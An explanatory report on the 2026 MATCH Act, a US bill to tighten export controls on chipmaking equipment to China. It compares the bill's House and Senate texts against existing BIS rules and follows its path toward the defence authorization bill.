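# Equipment and Servicing Restrictions in the MATCH Act of April 2026

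## Chipmaking equipment and the export controls already in force

The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act, or MATCH Act, is a bill before the US Congress about the machines that make computer chips. Representative Michael Baumgartner introduced the House bill (H.R. 8170) on 2 April 2026, and Senators Pete Ricketts and Andy Kim introduced a Senate bill (S. 4281) on 13 April. The House Foreign Affairs Committee took up an amended text of the House bill on 22 April. No version had become law by early December 2026.

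The House bill as introduced would ban sales of the most essential chipmaking tools to anywhere in a "country of concern", chiefly China, according to the Office of Congressman Michael Baumgartner's *Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment* (2026). It would also restrict exports, servicing and technical support to all factories run by any of five Chinese chipmakers. The United States already limits much of this trade under rules that the Commerce Department has been adding to since October 2022. The bill's effect on a given sale therefore depends on the machine, the buyer and the exporting country.

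### How a factory builds a chip

A chip starts as part of a wafer, a polished silicon disc usually 300 mm across, on which the factory builds the circuits one layer at a time. ArentFox Schiff, a law firm that advises exporters, lists photolithography, etch and deposition among the processes that form the circuits. The factory repeats these processes in a cycle to build up the layers.

In deposition, a machine covers the wafer with a thin film of insulator, metal or semiconductor, often by letting gases react on the hot surface and leave a solid behind. Next, in lithography, another machine coats the film with photoresist, a light-sensitive layer, and a scanner projects the image of a mask onto it, one small field at a time. A developing liquid washes away part of the resist, leaving openings in the shape of the circuit. Etching then carries that shape into the film, typically with a plasma,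 an electrically charged gas that removes the exposed material while the remaining resist shields the rest. The factory strips the resist, measures the result and starts on the next film. An advanced chip needs dozens of patterned layers, and each has to line up with the one below to within a few nanometres, an accuracy engineers call overlay.

Take away any of the three and the loop stops. Resist is temporary, so a pattern that nobody etches disappears with it, and an etcher with no pattern to follow strips the film everywhere. Good etch and deposition tools can, however, make up for some weakness in lithography. The finest pattern that a scanner can print in one exposure follows roughly from

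half-pitch = k₁ × λ / NA

where half-pitch is half the distance from one line to the next, λ is the wavelength of the light, NA (numerical aperture) measures how wide a cone of light the lens can use, and k₁ is a process factor, around 0.28 in good production. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) scanners of the relevant kind use light of 193 nm. Through air, with an NA of about 0.93, that gives 58 nm. Immersion DUV lithography puts a thin layer of water between lens and wafer, which raises the NA to 1.35 and brings the figure down to 40 nm. To go finer, chipmakers split one dense pattern over several exposures, or deposit and etch thin spacers along the edges of lines that they have already printed. This is multipatterning, and it lets a factory make chips that its scanner could never print in a single pass.

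Memory chips depend even more on deposition and etching. Manufacturers of 3D NAND, the storage memory in phones and data centres, stack the cells vertically, so progress means depositing more layers and then etching very deep, narrow holes through all of them. Cryogenic etch does this with the wafer held at a very low temperature. Baumgartner's office says the countrywide ban in the House bill as introduced would cover, at a minimum, immersion DUV and cryogenic etch.

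A handful of companies make most of these machines. The Dutch company ASML dominates lithography and is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet scanners, a generation beyond DUV. Japan's Nikon also makes immersion DUV scanners. Tokyo Electron, Japan's largest toolmaker, sells etch and deposition equipment and the machines that coat and develop resist. The American firms Applied Materials and Lam Research are strong in deposition and etch. KLA, also American, leads in the inspection and measurement tools that find defects between steps. German industry has a share through ASML's suppliers Zeiss and Trumpf, as Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026) points out. No American company makes an immersion scanner, so Washington can control the machine at the centre of the bill only by persuading the Dutch and Japanese governments or by claiming authority over foreign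 goods.

### How a US export control works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The EAR apply to goods in the United States and to US-made goods anywhere. They also apply to foreign-made goods whose share of US content exceeds a set level, called the de minimis threshold. Under foreign direct product rules, they cover some other foreign-made goods because US technology, software or equipment was used to make the goods or a part of them.

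Sensitive items have an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN), whose format the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) explains in its *Definitions of Terms*. The first digit is one of ten categories, and 3 stands for electronics. The letter is a product group, such as B for test, inspection and production equipment, D for software, or E for technology. So every code that begins with 3B covers equipment for making electronics, and 3D and 3E cover the related software and technology. The last three digits identify the entry. The chipmaking tools under the tightest controls are in certain paragraphs of 3B001 and 3B002, while 3B993 and 3B994 cover tools that BIS treats more leniently.

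Whether an exporter needs a license, which is case-by-case permission from BIS, depends on more than the code. Some requirements apply to an item only when it is going to certain destinations. For example, sending an immersion scanner of the most restricted type from the United States to China requires a license whoever the buyer is, because the rule covers all of "Country Group D:5" (the countries under a US arms embargo) and Macau.

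Other requirements depend on the end use, or what the buyer will do with the item. Under section 744.23 of the EAR, a supplier needs a license to send any item subject to the regulations, even an ordinary pump, if the supplier knows the item will help make chips at a Chinese factory that produces advanced chips. The same section covers items on the control list that will be used to develop or produce chipmaking equipment in China. End-user controls apply to named parties. BIS keeps an Entity List of foreign companies, institutes and individuals, and exports to them need a license even where the same goods could go to another buyer without one.

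Section 744.6 also restricts what "US persons" (citizens, residents and companies) may do to support advanced chip production in China, even when no American goods are involved. It matters most for engineers who install and repair machines.

End-use rules depend on what the supplier knows, and under the EAR knowledge includes having reason to know. BIS publishes "red flags", warning signs that a supplier must resolve before going ahead. One is an order from an older-generation factory for a machine designed for advanced chips. Another is an order from a distributor that does no manufacturing for equipment that suppliers normally customise for the final user.

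BIS judges each license application by a standard set in advance in the rules. Case-by-case review leaves the outcome open, a presumption of denial means refusal unless the applicant overcomes the presumption, and a policy of denial means refusal. Covington, a law firm, explains that BIS reviews applications for the most restricted tools under the policy in section 744.23, but case by case if no end-use or end-user rule would have required a license anyway. A license requirement for all of China therefore falls short of a ban.

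### The rules since October 2022

BIS issued the first of the current rules on 7 October 2022. The rule created a code, 3B090, for tools essential to advanced chips, and introduced the end-use controls on advanced factories and Chinese toolmakers and the restrictions on US persons. In January 2023 BIS extended the rules to Macau to stop goods from passing through it to the mainland.

A year after the first rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) revised it. The revision abolished 3B090, moved its contents into 3B001 and 3B002, added more types of tool, and widened the destinations from China and Macau to all of Country Group D:5. In the same document, BIS responded to 43 public comments, including several complaints that have persisted. Commenters said that existing multilateral controls were enough, that unilateral ones would push foreign firms to "design out" American parts, and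 that no ally had told its own citizens to stop supporting advanced chip production in China. BIS replied that it had taken "a scalpel approach" and that the security concerns were too urgent to wait for the Wassenaar Arrangement, the international forum that normally agrees on such lists.

The largest change to the tool controls came on 2 December 2024, with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). BIS had found that Chinese entities of concern were still buying tools made outside the United States, many of which relied on American technology or contained chips made with American equipment. It responded with two new foreign direct product rules and two new export classifications, 3B993 and 3B994, and moved some entries from 3B001 to 3B993. A companion rule added 140 organisations to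 the Entity List. By Covington's count, 16 entities then carried a new "footnote 5" marking, which exposes them to wider controls on foreign-made tools.

In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) corrected its definition of advanced memory chips. On 30 September 2025 it published a rule extending Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed entities. BIS suspended the rule for a year in November 2025, after about six weeks in force, and its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension until 10 January 2027.

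A further rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, covers AI chips rather than the tools that make them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a license for chips going to data centres, wherever they are, that will rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the rule as part of a long expansion of controls on chips and chipmaking equipment that has moved "in fits and starts", which seems true of the tool rules too.

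One principle runs through all of this. For the tools that matter most to advanced production, the exporter needs a license for any buyer in China. For tools that advanced and ordinary factories both use, the license requirement depends mainly on who the buyer is and what it makes. Covington reports BIS's reasoning about 3B993: such equipment can help to make advanced chips, but it has enough legitimate uses elsewhere that a license requirement for every party in China, with a presumption of denial, would go too far. For a tool shipped from the United States, the result looks roughly like this:

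| Buyer in China | Most restricted tools (listed paragraphs of 3B001 and 3B002) | Tools in 3B993 or 3B994 |
|---|---|---|
| Factory making only older chips, not on the Entity List | License needed | Generally no license |
| Factory making advanced-node chips | License needed | License needed, because of the end use |
| Company on the Entity List | License needed | License needed, because of the end user |

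Most of the remaining trade falls in the top right cell. But a seller of chipmaking equipment also needs a license if it cannot establish whether the factory makes advanced chips.

BIS wrote in December 2024 that it had calibrated the controls to target advanced production without significantly affecting global supply chains. It acknowledged that calibrated controls "tend to be more complex than broader controls".

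### Which chips count as advanced-node

Since so much depends on what a factory makes, the definition of an "advanced-node integrated circuit" in section 772.1 of the EAR carries a great deal of weight. As the text stood on 11 August 2026, BIS counted a chip as advanced-node if it met any of these tests:

- Logic chips (processors and the like): a non-planar transistor design, or a production node of 16/14 nm or less.
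- NAND memory: 128 layers or more.
- DRAM, a computer's working memory: a memory cell smaller than 0.0026 square micrometres, or a density above 0.20 gigabits per square millimetre, or more than 3,000 through-silicon vias per die.

In the logic test, a planar transistor is one that lies flat in the silicon, while a non-planar transistor has a channel that stands up as a fin or a stack of sheets so that the controlling gate can wrap around it. Node names stopped matching any physical length on the chip years ago, so the EAR define "16/14 nm" by reference to a figure in a 2016 industry roadmap.

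For DRAM, BIS has changed its mind twice about where the line falls:

| Rule | DRAM counts as advanced-node if it has |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | a half-pitch of 18 nm or less |
| December 2024 | a cell area below 0.0019 µm², or a density above 0.288 Gb/mm² |
| January 2025 | a cell area below 0.0026 µm², or a density above 0.20 Gb/mm², or over 3,000 through-silicon vias per die |

BIS explained in December 2024 that a factory could pack in much more memory without shrinking the half-pitch, by using more compact cell layouts or stacking dies. Manufacturers stack dies to build high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside AI processors, and the old half-pitch definition did not capture it. The density test does, because it divides the capacity of the whole stack by its footprint. Eight dies of 0.05 gigabits per square millimetre would each count as old technology, but stacking them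 gives a density of 0.40, double the present limit. Through-silicon vias, the vertical connections that run through each die in such a stack, are another sign of high-bandwidth memory.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) meant its December figures to keep the threshold at 18 nm and took them from the industry roadmap's model of an 18 nm chip. In the standard DRAM layout, a cell fills six squares whose sides are one half-pitch long, so the model's cell area is 6 × (0.018 µm)², or 0.00194 µm². After examining what memory makers actually produced at 18 nm, BIS (2025) changed the figure to 0.0026 µm², which is about a third larger and corresponds to a half-pitch of nearly 21 nm in the same formula. Under the December text, a factory could therefore make what the industry regarded as 18 nm DRAM and still fall outside the definition. The correction extended end-use and US-person controls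 to some DRAM factories that the December definition had missed.

Exporters had to comply with the December figures from 31 December 2024 and with the January figures from 31 January 2025, so the December figures applied for only one month. Older summaries still quote them. The revision also shows how sensitive this kind of threshold is to small changes, since a difference of 0.0007 square micrometres decided whether whole factories could buy American equipment freely.

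### The two gaps the sponsors want to close

The bill's sponsors say this system has two weaknesses, which the Office of Senator Pete Ricketts' *Ricketts, Kim to Introduce MATCH Act* (2026) labels "Entity-Based Gaps" and "Allied Asymmetry".

The first complaint is about controls that apply to particular companies or factories. Ricketts calls them a patchwork that Beijing evades through front companies. Neither his release nor Baumgartner's names a front company or a diverted machine, but two of the red flags that BIS added to its rules in December 2024 closely match this pattern, which suggests that the worry has some basis. One is a new customer that has the same senior managers or lead engineers as a company on the Entity List. The other is a new customer that requests an item or service the supplier had designed for a company now on the list. While the 2025 ownership rule is suspended,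 a parent company's listing also does not automatically extend to its subsidiaries.

BIS treats each building as a separate facility, so one company can run an advanced line that needs licenses for everything and, in another building, an older line that can buy many tools without any. If a bridge or passage lets wafers move between the two buildings, BIS presumes that both are advanced until the exporter shows otherwise. Machines can also be moved after delivery. One commenter on the October 2022 rule doubted that the US government could control equipment once it had reached China, since a foundry might resell part of a production line to a military supplier. BIS answered that such a transfer already needs its authorization and that toolmakers usually have staff on site who would notice. That answer is reasonable for a scanner, which needs constant attention from its maker, but weaker for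 simpler tools.

A forbidden sale is still illegal when made through a front company, because the end-use rule applies to any advanced factory, whatever name it uses. The front company helps the buyer by keeping the supplier from knowing that the equipment is going to such a factory. A countrywide requirement removes the need to find out, but it also covers factories that make only older chips.

The second complaint is that allies sell tools that American firms are barred from selling. Baumgartner's office says that allied governments have not fully matched US controls, and Ricketts' office adds that allied companies "backfill", selling and servicing tools in place of American suppliers. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who endorsed the bill, says that chipmaking equipment is the largest Dutch export to China, the second largest Japanese one and the third largest American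 one. Those rankings show that the trade is large for all three countries, but not how much of it consists of machines that an American firm could not have sold. Better evidence is BIS's finding in December 2024 that Chinese entities of concern had kept buying foreign-made tools. Even then, BIS largely exempted shipments from a group of allied countries, including the Netherlands and Japan, reasoning that their governments could impose their own controls.

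European officials reject the charge. Maroš Šefčovič, the EU's trade commissioner, said after a meeting of trade ministers on 30 November 2026 that European export controls work and that there is no leakage. Xinhua, China's state news agency, carried his remarks in a summary of a POLITICO report. They only partly address the sponsors' objection, because leakage would mean machines reaching China in breach of European rules, whereas the sponsors object to sales that those rules allow.

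## How the bill is built and how its text has changed

The sponsors want to address front companies and factory-by-factory rules by making most questions about the buyer irrelevant. Under the bill, certain machines could not go to China, except to some existing foreign-owned factories, and certain Chinese factories could receive almost nothing. Allied governments would get a deadline to adopt the same controls. If they missed it, the Commerce Department would have to try to impose the controls itself.

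That design is the same in every published version. The deadline, the strictness of the licensing and the list of machines have changed, so most statements about what the bill does are true of only one version. The House bill as introduced is the U.S. House of Representatives' *MATCH Act* (2026). The Senate bill is the U.S. Senate's *MATCH Act* (2026). The amended House bill is the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), which replaces everything in the original after the enacting clause.

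### The two prohibitions

The bill's countrywide controls would require an exporter to get a license to send any covered machine or component anywhere in a country of concern. BIS would review the application under a policy of denial or, in the amended House bill, a presumption of denial. It would no longer matter whether the buyer makes AI processors or chips for washing machines. A factory that already exists when the bill becomes law would be exempt as long as a company based outside the countries of concern still owns and operates it.

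The other prohibition applies to factories. A covered facility is, roughly, a plant in a country of concern that makes advanced-node chips, or any plant belonging to certain Chinese chipmakers or to a Chinese toolmaker. These plants would lose access to every "applicable item", which all three texts define as anything that is or can be made subject to the EAR. This includes foreign goods with any controlled US content, and foreign goods containing a chip presumably designed or made with American technology, software or equipment. Nearly all modern machines contain such a chip, so even a Japanese vacuum pump with an electronic controller would probably qualify.

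A covered facility could buy neither the pump nor a covered etching machine. A Chinese factory that makes only older power chips and has no tie to a covered company could keep buying the pump, but could not buy the etching machine.

Both House texts require Commerce to ensure that these factories are under "comprehensive" US restrictions. The strictness of the factory prohibition depends on that word, which neither text defines, but a later clause makes most of its meaning clear. Every year the agencies would have to certify to Congress that any applicable item going to a covered facility needs a license, and that officials review applications under a policy of denial (in the House bill as introduced) or a presumption of denial (in the amended House bill). BIS could not truthfully certify this if its rules were looser.

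### An order to write rules

All three texts of the bill are instructions to government agencies, so no shipment would become illegal on the day the president signed it. Exporters would continue to follow the existing EAR until BIS changed them.

The bill assigns the main work to the head of BIS and the Secretary of State. They would first review which equipment and factories qualify and send Congress the list. Meanwhile, they would negotiate with the allied governments whose companies make covered tools and report to Congress on the talks. Commerce would then publish regulations for American equipment and the covered factories. The two agencies would also tell Congress which allies had adopted matching controls, and Commerce would write further rules for machines from those that had not.

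BIS could act quickly once it had decided what to do, because both House texts apply section 1762 of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which exempts export rules from the usual requirement to seek public comment and from most court review. But none of the texts penalises the agencies for being late.

The interval also gives Chinese factories time to stockpile. All three waiver clauses mention this risk, but the agencies would have to report on their steps against stockpiling only if they extended the deadline.

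### The test for covered equipment

A machine or component is covered under the general test if it is an applicable item and the agencies determine that no country of concern makes it in high volume with capabilities comparable to the global market leader's. If Chinese toolmakers already make a comparable machine in high volume, American and allied firms lose sales under a ban that deprives Chinese factories of very little. The amended House bill's term for covered equipment, "key chokepoint semiconductor manufacturing equipment", reflects this reasoning.

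Applying the test is harder, because neither House text defines "high volume" or "comparable". The Senate bill has a definition for each of its terms:

- "In sufficient volumes", which replaces "high volume", means enough to meet 75 percent of current demand from all countries of concern.
- Capabilities are "comparable" if advanced chipmakers based outside the countries of concern, choosing a tool for mass production, would be indifferent between the Chinese tool and the market leader's, or would prefer the Chinese one. Cost, throughput, reliability and precision all count.

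If factories in the countries of concern want 200 of one type of etching machine each year, Chinese toolmakers would have to supply at least 150 before the controls on that type could be lifted. If they supplied only 140, the foreign versions would stay under control however good the Chinese product was. Even if they supplied 180, the agencies would still have to consider whether a company like TSMC or Samsung would be willing to use the Chinese machine.

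This standard is demanding because it depends on the judgment of foreign buyers with the most advanced production lines. A tool could fail it even if every Chinese factory were satisfied with it. The evidence may also be thin, since those buyers might avoid Chinese tools for reasons unrelated to performance, including pressure from Washington. The agencies would then have to guess what the buyers would otherwise do. Still, the Senate definitions give exporters criteria to argue over, while the House bill as introduced would let officials set the standard almost as high or low as they chose.

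The amended House bill leaves the terms undefined but requires the agencies to work out how they will apply them, to let companies submit information confidentially, and to give Congress the analysis behind each finding. It also names some components for the agencies to assess, including electrostatic chucks (which hold a wafer in place with electric charge), deep ultraviolet light sources, lasers, optics and certain radio-frequency power generators. The drafters evidently meant that if the agencies left one of these off the list, they would have to explain why and certify that the government has no information indicating that it qualifies. Few officials would make that certification lightly, so the procedure favours listing the named components.

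The texts also differ on what happens when Chinese toolmakers improve. In the House bill as introduced and the Senate bill, the agencies compare products as of the date of enactment, so if a Chinese company caught up two years later, that would not lift the restrictions on its foreign rivals' sales. The amended House bill has no such cut-off, and the agencies would repeat their review each year, so a machine could come off the list as Chinese products improved.

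That applies only to equipment outside a guaranteed minimum. Each text names categories that are covered whatever the general test would show:

- **House bill as introduced:** equipment, materials and software that already need a license for any destination in a country of concern; four kinds of machine, namely immersion DUV scanners, cryogenic etchers, tools that deposit cobalt, and tools that etch through-silicon vias or deposit material in them; and, presumptively, everything in 3B001, 3B002 and 3B993.
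- **Senate bill:** the same existing license requirements and the same four kinds of machine, plus everything in 3B993 that the agencies do not remove under the general test.
- **Amended House bill:** equipment, software and parts that already need a license under a presumption of denial; everything in 3B001 and 3B002; and one group of lithography machines in 3B993.

"Presumptively" means that the agencies could remove an item. The House bill as introduced let them do so for 3B001, 3B002 and 3B993. The amended House bill covers much less of 3B993 by name, but it gives the agencies no way to remove anything in 3B001 or 3B002.

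### The three texts compared

| | House bill as introduced | Senate bill | Amended House bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries of concern | China (with Hong Kong and Macau), Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia, and others that the Secretary of State designates from Country Group D:5 | The "covered nations" in 10 U.S.C. 4872(f) | The same as the House bill as introduced, without Cuba |
| License standard for exports | Policy of denial | Policy of denial | Presumption of denial |
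| License standard for servicing | Policy of denial | Policy of denial | License required |
| Review of equipment and factories | 60 days | 60 days | 90 days |
| US rules due | 150 days | 150 days | 240 days |
| Decision on allies' controls due | 150 days | 150 days | 240 days |
| Waiver | One, of up to 90 days | One, of up to 90 days, for the decision on allies only | One, of up to 60 days, for the decision on allies only |
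| Sunset | 5 years | None | 5 years |

Which list of countries the bill uses makes little practical difference, because China is on every version and buys far more chipmaking equipment than the others. The Senate sponsors took their list from a defence procurement law, in which Congress defined the covered nations in 2018 as China, Iran, North Korea and Russia. Cuba was removed from the House bill but could be covered again, since it belongs to Country Group D:5 and the Secretary of State could designate it.

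The license standard matters more, because a presumption of denial leaves an applicant some chance of approval. How large that chance is depends on the administration in office. An administration that wanted to trade equipment sales for something else from Beijing would have more room to do so under the amended House bill than under either of the other texts.

All three waivers have similar conditions. The agencies would have to certify that an extension serves national security and that the allied government concerned is taking concrete, verifiable steps towards equivalent controls. The waivers in the Senate bill and the amended House bill apply only to the deadline for the decision on allies. The waiver in the House bill as introduced covers "the 150-day deadline" in a subsection that contains two such deadlines, so it seems to let the agencies delay the American rules as well.

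If Commerce used the waiver in the amended House bill, American toolmakers would come under the new rules on day 240, while their foreign competitors could have up to 60 more days to sell. This is the asymmetry the sponsors want to end. Two other clauses in the amended text seem designed to prevent it, but they create problems too.

One of them forbids any waiver that would let allied controls have less practical effect than American ones, or that would harm the technology leadership of American companies. On a strict reading, Commerce might never be able to use the waiver. The other is a rule of construction, an instruction on how to interpret the act, which provides that nothing in the act directs the agencies to enact unilateral controls when an ally's controls lack the same practical effect. American toolmakers could cite it to argue that BIS need not tighten the rules on them while Dutch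 or Japanese rivals remain free to sell. BIS could reply that the clause limits only what the act orders, and that other law already allows the agency to impose unilateral controls. The courts have little role in export rules, so the argument would probably stay within the government.

The five-year sunset would end Congress's order to the agencies, but not necessarily the regulations that carry it out. BIS writes its regulations under the Export Control Reform Act, so it could presumably keep the new ones in force after the MATCH Act lapsed. It would also be free to relax them, which the Senate bill would not allow unless Congress changed the law.

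### The calendar from a hypothetical signing

Suppose the president signed one of these texts on 1 January 2027. The dates would run as follows:

| Step | House bill as introduced; Senate bill | Amended House bill |
|---|---|---|
| Review of equipment and factories | 2 March 2027 | 1 April 2027 |
| Account to Congress of talks with allies | 1 April 2027 | 1 May 2027 |
| US rules and decision on allies' controls | 31 May 2027 | 29 August 2027 |
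| First annual report to Congress | 30 June 2027 | 30 June 2027 |
| Decision on allies' controls after the longest waiver | 29 August 2027 | 28 October 2027 |
| Expiry | 1 January 2032 (House bill); none (Senate bill) | 1 January 2032 |

The amended House bill gives allies 240 days after signing without a waiver, the same as the House bill as introduced allowed with its full waiver. A waiver under the amended bill, though shorter than the original one, could extend that to 300 days.

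These dates are deadlines, and BIS could act sooner. It could also act later on machines from allied countries. The rules for those machines follow from the decision on allies' controls, and none of the texts sets a separate deadline for issuing them.

The amended House bill also contains what looks like a drafting error. The first annual report is due on day 180 and must include the certificate that exports of covered equipment need a license under a presumption of denial. But Commerce has until day 240 to write the rules imposing that requirement. In the House bill as introduced, the rules were due on day 150, before the certificate on day 180. Whoever extended the deadline for the rules seems not to have adjusted the one for the report. The agencies would have to either finish the rules early or send Congress an incomplete report.

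Press reports often give the deadline as 150 days without naming a version of the bill. Stan (2026), in *Dutch minister says US chip curbs bill puts Europe at a disadvantage*, did so on 27 November, seven months after the House committee took up a text with a 240-day deadline. The 150-day figure is correct for the House bill as introduced and for the Senate bill, but not for the amended House bill. It could still be correct for whatever Congress passes, because a Senate text has become the main vehicle for the legislation.

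### From two bills to the defence bill

Baumgartner introduced the House bill with ten co-sponsors, five from each party, and it went to the Foreign Affairs Committee. In the Senate, Republican James Risch and the Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, joined Ricketts and Kim, and their bill went to the Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs.

Reuters reported a scaling-back of the bill in mid-April. Baumgartner's substitute text, with a print date of 20 April, extends the deadline and softens the license standard. It also removes the four named kinds of machine from the minimum list and the company names from the opening findings, which have no legal force but indicate whom Congress has in mind. The House bill as introduced named fifteen companies: Huawei, four other chipmakers and ten toolmakers. The Senate bill names only Huawei and the four other chipmakers.

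The substitute also fixes the definition of advanced-node chips and the equipment codes in the minimum list as they stood on 1 January 2026. BIS could have widened or narrowed the class of covered factories under the House bill as introduced by editing its own definition, but under the amended bill a later edit would change only the EAR, not the factories that the act requires BIS to restrict. This is a real constraint, because BIS changed the definition for DRAM twice in about two months.

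The committee approved the bill by 36 votes to 8 on 22 April, according to American Compass, a conservative policy group that supports it. The bill drew more opposition than two other chip bills the committee had passed, the AI OVERWATCH Act on sales of advanced chips (42 to 2) and the Chip Security Act on tracking chips after export (42 to 0).

Supporters then looked for a way to get the bill through the rest of the legislative process. The National Defense Authorization Act sets policy and authorises spending for the US military, and Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century. Members routinely try to attach bills to it that might never get a vote on their own. The Senate Armed Services Committee reported its version, the U.S. Senate's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), on 15 June.

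A day later Baumgartner had a MATCH Act amendment ready for the House version. This text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), follows the amended House bill closely, with 240 days, a waiver of up to 60, a presumption of denial and a five-year sunset. The differences are mostly small:

- The agencies would consult allies when deciding which equipment and factories to list.
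- Their review would compare Chinese tools with those that the United States and allied countries sell, where the earlier text has the global market leader's product.
- The waiver clause no longer requires the concurrence of the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy.
- The agencies could keep several certifications and reports confidential.

Confidentiality could matter to exporters because the annual report lists the covered equipment and factories, and under this text a company might learn what was on those lists only when BIS published its rules. The June text also fixes some faulty wording. The April version would have made allies require licenses "for all applicable items" without naming a destination, which, taken literally, would cover exports of nearly everything to everywhere. The June version limits the requirement to items going to a covered facility.

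The House passed its defence bill, H.R. 8800, in July (House Republican Conference, *House Republicans Pass FY2027 NDAA to Rebuild America's Arsenal of Freedom*, 2026). According to *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026), the press reported in mid-July that all three export-control bills were going into the Senate's defence bill. The Chinese embassy in Washington objected to "inserting negative content about China into the draft legislation".

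American Compass and two other conservative groups wrote to House leaders to support keeping the three bills in the final version. They called the MATCH Act text in the Senate manager's amendment "a stronger version" than the one the House committee had passed. A manager's amendment is a package of changes proposed by the senators in charge of a bill. The groups urged House leaders to "join your Senate colleagues", which suggests that the Senate was the chamber advancing the proposal.

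Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed on 3 December to attach the three bills. His consent mattered because the Senate bill had been waiting in his committee since April, and *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) described him as the last lawmaker whose approval was needed. The article also reports that the negotiated text would give allies 150 days to align their controls and would require companies such as ASML to get US permission to service restricted tools in China, instead of banning that work outright. If that is accurate, the negotiators combined the Senate bill's deadline with the amended House bill's approach to servicing, and the result matches none of the three texts compared above. The article relies partly on Bloomberg's reporting and quotes no legislative text, so it is better evidence of the direction of the talks than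 of the bill's wording.

Senators gave conflicting accounts over the following days. On 7 December, IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026) quoted Jim Banks, the Republican sponsor of the AI OVERWATCH Act, describing export-control legislation from Ricketts and others as "baked into" the defence bill. The next day, IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026), citing POLITICO, reported that Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator, had said the MATCH Act was too broad, needed changes first, and might be left out of the defence bill and delayed until the next year. Gallego expected enough political support to keep restricting exports of advanced chip technology to China, so he objected more to the bill's scope than to its purpose. The Dutch trade minister was travelling to Washington that week to argue against the bill.

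On the evening of 8 December, the House had in print a combined defence text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). None of its nine division titles refers to export controls. The titles are weak evidence of whether the text includes the MATCH Act, because Baumgartner's June amendment would have placed the Act in a subtitle of the House bill, and the last division is titled "Other Matters".

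If the MATCH Act has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will expire, as all unpassed bills do. The sponsors would then have to reintroduce it under new numbers in a Congress with different members, and could start from any of the versions now in circulation.

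## Selling an immersion DUV scanner to a Chinese factory

A hypothetical Chinese company makes 28 nm chips for cars and wants to buy another immersion scanner, ASML's NXT:1980i. The company is not on the Entity List, and none of its factories makes advanced-node chips. Current US rules generally don't require a license for this sale. ASML does need a license from the Dutch government, which may well grant it. Every version of the MATCH Act would put the scanner under countrywide controls, and the company would almost certainly be unable to buy it.

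Supporters of the bill object to a sale like this because a scanner that prints 28 nm chips can also print 7 nm chips with enough extra processing.

### How one scanner serves both 28 nm and 7 nm

An immersion scanner can print a half-pitch of about 40 nm, or a full pitch (one line plus one gap) of about 80 nm. The tightest wiring on a typical 28 nm chip has a pitch of around 90 nm, so the scanner can print it in one exposure. A dry scanner's minimum pitch is about 116 nm. Most chipmakers therefore switched to immersion for their finest layers at the 45 nm or 32 nm generation, years before anyone made a logic chip that counts as advanced-node today.

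A 7 nm chip needs wiring at a pitch of about 40 nm, half of what the scanner can manage. A factory without EUV can get there through self-aligned double patterning:

1. The scanner prints temporary lines at a pitch of 80 nm.
2. A deposition tool coats them with a thin, even film.
3. An etcher strips the film from the flat surfaces, so that it survives only on the side walls of each line.
4. The factory removes the temporary lines. Each one leaves two thin walls behind, and the pitch is now 40 nm.

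A second round halves the pitch again, so a factory can start with lines printed 120 nm apart and make the transistor fins of a 7 nm chip, which stand about 30 nm apart. The walls form closed loops around the temporary lines, so the factory needs further exposures to cut the loops into separate wires or fins.

TSMC made its first 7 nm chips in 2018 without EUV. SMIC, China's largest foundry, cannot buy EUV machines and now makes 7 nm chips the same way. It makes 7 nm processors for Huawei's phones and was working to double its 7 nm capacity in 2026, according to The Next Web's *The US wants to cut off China's chip equipment*. It has also begun pilot runs at 5 nm, but too many of those chips are still faulty.

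All this takes a lot of scanner time. Suppose, in round numbers, a scanner can expose 4,000 wafers a day, and a 28 nm chip needs 10 immersion exposures while a 7 nm chip needs 50. The same scanner supports 400 finished wafers a day at 28 nm, but only 80 at 7 nm. A chipmaker that wants to double its 7 nm output needs many more scanners, so the number of immersion machines China buys matters as well as their quality.

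### The resolution test

Current US rules sort scanners by two measurements, resolution and overlay. For resolution, the Bureau of Industry and Security uses the "minimum resolvable feature", or MRF:

MRF = K × λ / NA

This is the half-pitch formula again, with the process factor, here called K, fixed at 0.25. A scanner that uses light of 193 nm or longer meets the test if its MRF is 45 nm or less. For an immersion scanner with an aperture of 1.35, the result is

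0.25 × 193 / 1.35 = 35.7 nm

which is well inside the limit. No factory prints lines that fine in one exposure, because 0.25 is the theoretical minimum for K and good production achieves about 0.28. The minimum comes from the way a lens forms an image. A row of parallel lines on the mask splits the light into several beams, and finer lines spread the beams further apart. The lens has to collect at least two neighbouring beams, since it is the interference between them that recreates the lines on the wafer. In the most favourable arrangement, one beam enters at one edge of the lens and its neighbour at the opposite edge. That allows a pitch of λ / (2 × NA), and so a half-pitch of 0.25 × λ / NA.

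Dry scanners cannot pass the test. Numerical aperture is the refractive index of whatever lies between lens and wafer, multiplied by the sine of the steepest angle at which light arrives. The index of air is 1 and a sine never exceeds 1, so a dry lens cannot have an aperture above 1. Even a perfect one would give

0.25 × 193 / 1 = 48.25 nm

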